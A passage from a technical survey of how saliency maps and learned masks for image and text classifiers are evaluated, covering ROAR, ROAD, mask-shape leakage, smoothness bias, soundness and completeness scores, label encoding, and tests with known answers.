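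ROAR has a problem with redundancy. If a map marks only one of two seals, the new classifier can learn to use the other, and accuracy may not fall at all. Hooker and colleagues respond that accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is removed, so testing several removal levels can reveal the redundancy. But ROAR still scores a map against all the evidence that a classifier could learn to use, so a map that correctly shows that the original classifier relies on seal A alone would get a poor score. Llorente and colleagues object more generally that retraining changes the weights, so the result no longer describes the original model.

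### What the shape of a mask gives away

Retraining also lets the new classifier learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. The original classifier never had this information. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object, but the hole shows where it was, so the new classifier is still accurate and ROAR gives the map a bad score.

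Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the locations of removed pixels reveal about an image's class. They trained a ResNet-18 only on masks from CIFAR-10 images, without the pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one attribution method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

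In terms of information theory, what an edited image x′ reveals about the class C is

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where M is the mask and I measures shared information. The first term is the information in the visible pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is whatever the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the edited image. With a constant fill, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the shape counts in full.

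The remedy is to fill the missing pixels in a way that hides the mask. Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages. ROAD (remove and debias), the protocol that Trędowicz and colleagues used for SEAMS, uses this fill.

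The fill made different versions of the test agree much more closely. The table shows rank correlations for eight saliency methods, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Comparison | Constant fill | Estimated fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first or least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first or least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
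| With or without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD leaves out retraining because retraining hardly changed the ranking any more. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. Without retraining, the test again uses the original classifier, which answers Llorente and colleagues' objection.

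Agreement between the two removal orders is not valuable in itself. In the two-seal example, they should disagree about a map that marks only one seal. Rong and colleagues accept that the orders may measure different qualities and that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

### An advantage for blurry maps

The control experiment for SEAMS showed that ROAD's fill can reconstruct much of a picture from scattered pixels but not from a solid box. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026), Song, Cha and Seo show how strongly the shape of the removed region alone affects ROAR. They removed either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained the classifier.

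| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither choice involves a classifier, yet by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a far better explanation.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps before the test. Across nine kinds of map, three datasets and three removal levels, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, an operation that uses only the map cannot add information about the classifier, so the better scores must have another source.

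A noisy map may contain the right information but rank pixels badly. Blurring could then improve the ranking without adding information, which is consistent with the theorem. But this cannot explain the result for random rectangles, so at least part of the gain comes from the scores favoring compact shapes.

This bias matters for learned masks because many are smooth by design. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM slightly outperformed its own, more detailed maps. After smoothing, the detailed maps did about as well as the other two, so the difference was apparently due to smoothness rather than better evidence.

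Newer proposals have not settled the matter. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) introduces Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares methods across multiple settings so that their ranking does not depend on a single choice. F-Fidelity (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the classifier on randomly masked images, so the training masks carry no information about the class. At test time it removes only a random portion of the marked pixels to keep the edited images similar to the fine-tuning images. Like Hase and colleagues' training on masked text, F-Fidelity evaluates a modified classifier.

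### Optimising for the score

Suppose a method searches for a mask that gives a high class probability on the masked-in image and a low one on the masked-out image. Insertion and deletion measure these same probabilities at many mask sizes, so the method should beat others that don't optimise them. Beating them shows that the search worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the mask identifies what the classifier relied on in the original image.

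Hsia and colleagues show how far apart the score and the explanation can be. They raised the scores of text classifiers without changing any explanation, by wrapping each classifier in a second program:

1. A detector looks at the input and decides whether it is a full text, only the highlighted words for some label, or a text without its highlighted words.
2. For a full text, the original classifier answers as usual, so its predictions and explanations stay the same.
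3. For highlighted words alone, the program gives their label a probability of 1.
4. For a text without its highlighted words, it gives that label a probability of 0.

The detector is easy to train because fragments look nothing like normal text. The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted. LIME and Integrated Gradients are the text versions of the image methods.

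| Source of the highlighted words | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words scored far higher with the wrapper than any real method did without it. Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on average, because the original classifier was already confident when given only the highlighted words.

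A mask search on a frozen classifier cannot use this trick, because the wrapper changes how the classifier responds to fragments. But the experiment shows a weakness in all these scores. They depend on how the classifier behaves on edited inputs, which can be unrelated to how it behaves on normal ones.

The risk is greater when the classifier itself is trained to improve the score. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* makes the insertion and deletion scores differentiable and uses them to train the classifier. A classifier trained this way might come to rely on fewer pixels, or it might only learn to respond differently to the fill. The scores alone don't show which happened.

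Using a separate model to score explanations does not fully solve the problem. EVAL-X trains an independent model on randomly masked texts and measures its accuracy on the highlighted words. It is meant to catch explanations that encode the label, for example by highlighting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues devised two simple encoding schemes that still achieved optimal scores.

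They conclude that these metrics stop being useful once people optimise them, but they don't conclude that this must happen to every metric. The definition of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data, came after years of rejected alternatives, and they think explanation metrics could develop the same way.

Optimising a well-defined property is reasonable if the user wants that property. For example, a mask that keeps the prediction with 5% of a photograph visible and the rest blurred shows that 5% can be enough under that blur, however the search found the mask. The circularity objection applies when researchers use the optimised score to claim that one method explains the classifier better than another. A test that the search did not optimise, such as a crop without any fill or a fill not used in the search, is more informative for that claim. SEAMS's masks preserved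 the prediction much less well when plain grey replaced the blurred fill.

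## Whether a good mask shows what the classifier used

Suppose a search returns a mask over a seal's face, and the classifier still gives "seal" a probability of 0.95 when only the face is visible. It is natural to conclude that the classifier used the face to recognise the seal in the full photograph. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The masked-in image keeps the prediction.
2. The fill adds no evidence for the class.
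3. The shape of the mask carries no signal of its own.
4. The classifier treats masked images as it treats natural ones.

Anyone can check the first premise by running the classifier, but the other three are assumptions. Even if all four hold, they show only that the face was enough, and the classifier may have relied on other parts of the photograph too. Shitole and colleagues count about five sufficient regions per image when two regions are allowed to share one patch. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) therefore uses a beam search to collect as many sufficient regions as it can find in each image.

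At best, then, a good mask marks evidence that the classifier can use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, similarly recommends saliency methods in general for triage, debugging and initial audits, but not as the only evidence about a model's internal computation.

### Masks for labels the classifier rejects

If neither the fill nor the mask's shape could add evidence, it should be hard to find a convincing mask for a label that the classifier rejects. Gupta and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. For one photograph of a bird, the classifier gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. They searched for a mask for each label, then uncovered the photograph's pixels on a grey background in the order given by the mask. The probability averaged about 0.90 for "bird" and about 0.71 for "frog", each with its own mask. Every uncovered pixel came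 from the photograph of the bird, and the search already included a smoothness penalty.

Gupta and colleagues borrow two terms from logic to describe the problem. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Here the statement is that the classifier sees a certain label in the image, and the mask is the proof. Let f be the label's probability on the full image and g its average probability as the pixels appear on grey. Then

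- completeness = min(g / f, 1)
- soundness = min(f / g, 1)

Each score for an image is the lowest value over all the labels. Gupta and colleagues set floors, ε₁ for g in the first formula and ε₂ for f in the second, so that labels with negligible probabilities do not dominate.

"Learned Masks for Saliency" works through the example of an ImageNet photograph to which the classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. The table compares the paper's method, with strong and weak smoothing, to Phang and colleagues' masking network. The published scores were calculated from unrounded probabilities.

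| | Strong smoothing | Weak smoothing | Phang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| g for "desk" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| g for "desktop computer" | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Completeness | 0.97 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Soundness | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |

With strong smoothing, "desk" has the lower completeness (0.65 / 0.67) and "desktop computer" has the lower soundness (0.13 / 0.15). Weak smoothing would score better on an insertion test that used only the top label. But the weakly smoothed mask for "desktop computer" more than doubles that label's probability, so it does worse on the soundness test.

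A mask can be accurate and still have a low soundness score. In the earlier toy example of a seal with a ball, the classifier gives "beach ball" a probability of only 0.12 on the full image, because the seal's score is higher. With only the ball visible, the probability is almost 1. A mask that keeps only the ball is accurate, but its soundness on that masked image would be 0.12. Gupta and colleagues found sensible separate masks for elephants and zebras in the same photograph, and they leave open how to extend soundness to images with several correct labels. The mask for "frog" is a clearer failure, because the photograph shows a bird.

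### What smoothness buys

Gupta and colleagues measured how the total variation penalty affects both scores on CIFAR-10:

| Weight of the penalty | Completeness | Worst-case soundness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The floor ε₂ was 0.1 in this experiment, and g cannot exceed 1, so the lowest possible soundness score is 0.10. Without the penalty, the search could therefore raise some wrong label to nearly full probability in almost every image. A score of 0.19 corresponds to a g of about 0.5, which is still far too high for a label the classifier rejects.

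They say the penalty greatly improves soundness for a small loss in completeness. In this table, soundness rises by 0.09 and completeness falls by 0.19. The trade-off looks better when they check only the classifier's two most likely labels. Soundness then rises from 0.17 to 0.57 and completeness falls from 0.92 to 0.77, but checking fewer labels also gives the search fewer chances to support a wrong label.

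Results were much better on the larger photographs of Imagenette, where ε₂ was 0.001:

| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same, with weaker smoothing | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| The same, with a full-resolution mask | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| The same, with a grey fill during the search | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| iGOS++ | 0.61 | 0.71 |
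| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.38 | 0.69 |

An average of 0.84 means that at least two thirds of the images scored 0.5 or more. In those images, no wrong label's g was more than twice its original probability or 0.002, whichever is larger. Masks like the one for "frog" are therefore much harder to find when the photographs are large, the mask is coarse and the smoothness penalty is strong.

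Gupta and colleagues' method pastes the selected pixels onto ten random training photographs at each of 2,000 steps, so no single fill can supply the evidence and the selected pixels have to outweigh the rest of the picture. Replacing the photographs with a grey fill lowered both scores, even though the test uses grey.

Random noise reaches a soundness of 0.69, so soundness means little without completeness. Phang and colleagues' network does well on soundness partly because it returns the same mask for every label. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do the same, its soundness rose sharply. They suggest also checking completeness on the less likely labels, where methods that ignore the label do badly.

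#### A theorem about smooth masks

They also prove that smoothness can help in a simple case without images. Suppose a classifier adds up one contribution from each input and answers "yes" if the total is positive. If the contributions are +3, −1, +3, −1, +3 and −1, the total is 6 and the answer is "yes", but a mask that keeps only the three negative inputs gives −3, which supports "no". If the mask has to be an unbroken run of three inputs, its total is always 5 or 1, so it can't support "no".

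The theorem covers a linear classifier with d inputs, where the inputs and the weights are both vectors of length 1 and no single value is much larger than the rest. The margin, which is the size of the total, is at least γ. After a random shuffle of the inputs, each of these statements holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

- some run with a length on the order of (1/γ²) × log(1/δ) supports the classifier's answer
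- no run with a length on the order of (1/γ²) × log(d/δ) supports the opposite answer

The proof treats a run as a random sample of the contributions. The average contribution has the same sign as the answer, so the total of a long enough sample almost certainly has that sign too. The second length contains d because the statement has to hold for every run at once.

The shuffle is essential, because if the order were +3, +3, +3, −1, −1, −1, the last three inputs would support "no". Photographs are more like this unshuffled order, since the pixels of an object lie together. The theorem helps explain why smoothness works against scattered artifacts, but it does not rule out a compact region that favours another class.

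### Labels hidden in the choice of pixels

A trained masking network can also signal the class through the position of the pixels it keeps. Suppose it has to keep one pixel from each photograph of a seal or an otter, and both top corners are always the same grey sky. It could keep the left corner for every seal and the right corner for every otter. A second network trained on these masked images would soon reach 100% accuracy. Neither pixel contains any information about the animal, but its position reveals how the masking network classified the photograph.

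Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a selector and a predictor together on handwritten digits, using a method called L2X, and the predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time from one selected pixel per image. They also proved that this is the best strategy for such a pair if the image determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and each selected pixel carries a penalty. The best selector then keeps at most one pixel, because ten pixel positions are enough to encode ten digits.

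They also introduced EVAL-X, the test whose evaluator trains on randomly masked inputs. Because the positions of the remaining pixels are unrelated to the label, the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from them. Their own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor in the same way and then trains the selector using that predictor. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains the predictor and selector together.

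| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Dabkowski and Gal's masking network is less prone to this problem because their classifier is frozen and cannot learn a code. The masking network can exploit only patterns to which the classifier already responds. Formby and colleagues, however, train the two together. Their noise fill makes the mask's outline harder to read but does not rule out a code. EVAL-X would be a suitable way to check for one.

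#### When the deciding input stays hidden

In a subtler kind of encoding, the explanation includes relevant inputs but omits the one that made them relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, means that a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that selects only the more useful image omits the troponin level that made it more useful.

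Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both kinds. An explanation encodes if knowing which inputs the method selected adds information about the label beyond what the values of those inputs give.

In one of their examples, a, b and c are fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. An explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. If we know only that a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, because it depends on a only half of the time. But the explanation shows a only when the label depends on it, so the selection of a raises that probability to 0.9.

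The ROAR test gives this explanation the best possible score, since what remains after removing the selected input says nothing about the label. EVAL-X does better but can still prefer it to an explanation that encodes nothing. Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a multiple of the information that the selection adds. Working out both scores for this example, with their multiple of 20, gives the following values (higher is better):

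| Inputs shown | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Whichever of a and b matters, without c | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If an explanation may show only one input, EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation first. REAL-X produced such explanations in an experiment by Puli and colleagues. They built images from four patches, in which a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When limited to a single patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal and left out the colour in every image.

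They prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot encode, assuming the evaluator has learned the true probabilities. Hsia and colleagues built encoding schemes that score high, but they scored them with an imperfect evaluator, so their result does not contradict the proof.

A mask search on a frozen classifier has some protection here. If the classifier uses the colour to determine which animal counts, hiding the colour should lower the class probability, unless the classifier happens to respond to the fill as it would to the right colour. Puli and colleagues also distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data. A test of what a classifier used must take the classifier's own predictions as labels instead of the true labels.

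### Pixels that mean nothing to people

The remaining premise is that the classifier treats masked images as it treats natural ones. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues set the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image to zero, least important first, until only 5% were left. The remaining pixels look like scattered dots. The table compares the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on ordinary images with that of people. Four participants classified a sample of the reduced images, and Carter and colleagues took the figure for people on whole images from an earlier source.

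| Pixels kept | ResNet18 | People |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | about 94% |
| Chosen 5% | 94.8% | 19.2% |
| Random 5% | 10.1% | not tested |

On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed only 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence, and many of them lay near the image's border. In an image of a pizza, the pixels followed the edge of the plate and the table, in one of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky.

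The explanation may be at fault. A sparse pattern of dots is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output on it may not show much about how it handles a whole photograph. Carter and colleagues argue instead that the explanation is accurate and the classifier is flawed. They call the flaw overinterpretation, meaning high confidence based on regions without any feature that a person would recognise. If a classifier relies on meaningless patterns, they argue, a faithful method should return them.

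Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels carry real statistical signals from the dataset. Their main evidence is that the patterns generalise. New ResNet18 networks trained only on the chosen 5% of pixels reached 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on random pixels.

Label encoding is another possible explanation. There are more than 2²⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 of 1,024 pixels, and the original network's predictions guided the choice, even for the test images. The new networks could therefore have inferred those predictions from the pixels' positions alone. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that evaluations with retrained models can give high scores to masks that encode labels in this way. An evaluator trained on randomly placed pixels, as in EVAL-X, would help distinguish the two explanations.

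Other networks mostly misclassified the dots. Pixels chosen for one ResNet18 gave 94.8% accuracy on that network but 25.8% on a second ResNet18 trained in the same way. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that many different patterns can support the same label. One would also expect this drop if the search had exploited quirks of the first network's weights.

One of their remedies was to drop a random 20% of pixels during both training and testing. The sufficient subsets grew, which suggests that they had been small partly because the classifier was unfamiliar with missing pixels. ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 75.1% to 80.4%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by one point. This improvement suggests that the original classifier also had a real weakness.

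Both readings therefore seem partly right. The dots are sufficient for that network's prediction with that fill, which is a real and undesirable property of the network. But the network may still use the rest of the picture when it is present.

The size of a sufficient region doesn't reliably indicate whether the classifier is wrong, either. Carter and colleagues found that sufficient subsets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that they were larger. The two studies used different search methods and classifiers.

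### What a human-looking mask proves

A smoothness penalty would rule out most of these scattered patterns, but it would also hide them if the classifier depended on them. Gupta and colleagues accept that a pattern that looks like an artifact to a person may affect the network's prediction, so they justify smoothness by its effect on soundness and not by how natural the masks look. If a mask has a clean outline around a seal, that is partly because of the smoothness penalty.

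Localisation accuracy has a similar limit. If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow, an accurate mask covers the snow and fails the test, while a mask over the bear passes and misleads the user. Good localisation shows that a method can find objects, which is useful for other purposes, but it is evidence about the classifier only if we already know the classifier relies on the object. Researchers still use this test. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark from August 2026, runs 13 saliency methods on eight networks, and one of its five measures is a comparison with object outlines.

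### Tests with known answers

One way around this is to explain a model whose workings are known. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the neural network with a formula in one of its experiments. The output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible:

output = (visible pixels on the object) / (all pixels on the object)

The experiment uses a model in which every pixel of the object counts equally and the contributions add up. The object's outline is therefore the correct answer by construction, and the experiment compares saliency maps with it on 574 photographs. But sufficient regions are hardest to interpret when evidence is redundant, as when a photograph shows two seals and either is enough for the prediction, or when parts work only together. This model includes neither case.

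Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, control what a real network can learn. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to train networks in three settings:

- a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it helps to predict the label
- the same watermark on half of each, so that it says nothing about the label
- no watermark

The networks from the first setting did use the watermark. Their score for separating cats from dogs (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 when the watermark was still associated with dogs to 0.79 when it appeared equally often on both.

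A saliency method that shows what a network learned should therefore mark the watermark much more strongly in the first setting. Clark and colleagues tested five versions of gradient and backward-propagation methods and measured the importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on images without watermarks, and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

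Some importance in the second setting may be legitimate, since a network could use the watermark's visible parts to infer what lies beneath it, but this cannot explain the third setting. The result calls for serious caution about the famous cases in which a saliency map exposed a watermark, because the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not used it.

The five methods did not include learned masks. A mask search tests whether the prediction holds without the watermark, so it ought to distinguish the settings better, but artifacts could still distort the result. Clark and colleagues' three kinds of network would be a good test of this.

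Jethani and colleagues tested learned selectors on artificial datasets in which each example consists of 11 random numbers, and the last number controls which of the others determine the label. REAL-X selected the last number every time, while the three jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. However, REAL-X selected more irrelevant numbers than INVASE. They made up as much as 11% of REAL-X's selections, compared with at most 3% of INVASE's.

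### Whether masks help people

A mask could also be judged by whether it helps people predict what the classifier will do. In the earlier study of structured attention graphs, seeing several sufficient regions made people much better at this. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, people who saw a single map from Grad-CAM or I-GOS did slightly worse than people with no explanation, though not significantly. I-GOS is a learned-mask method, so an optimised mask helped no more here than an ordinary saliency map.

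Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank the pixels that four methods had selected from 50 chest X-rays, judging whether they were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. This shows that its selections were meaningful to experts, but a radiologist can find a region convincing whether or not the classifier relies on it. Asking people to predict the classifier's response to a covered image is a better test, because they can succeed only if they learn something about the classifier from the explanation.
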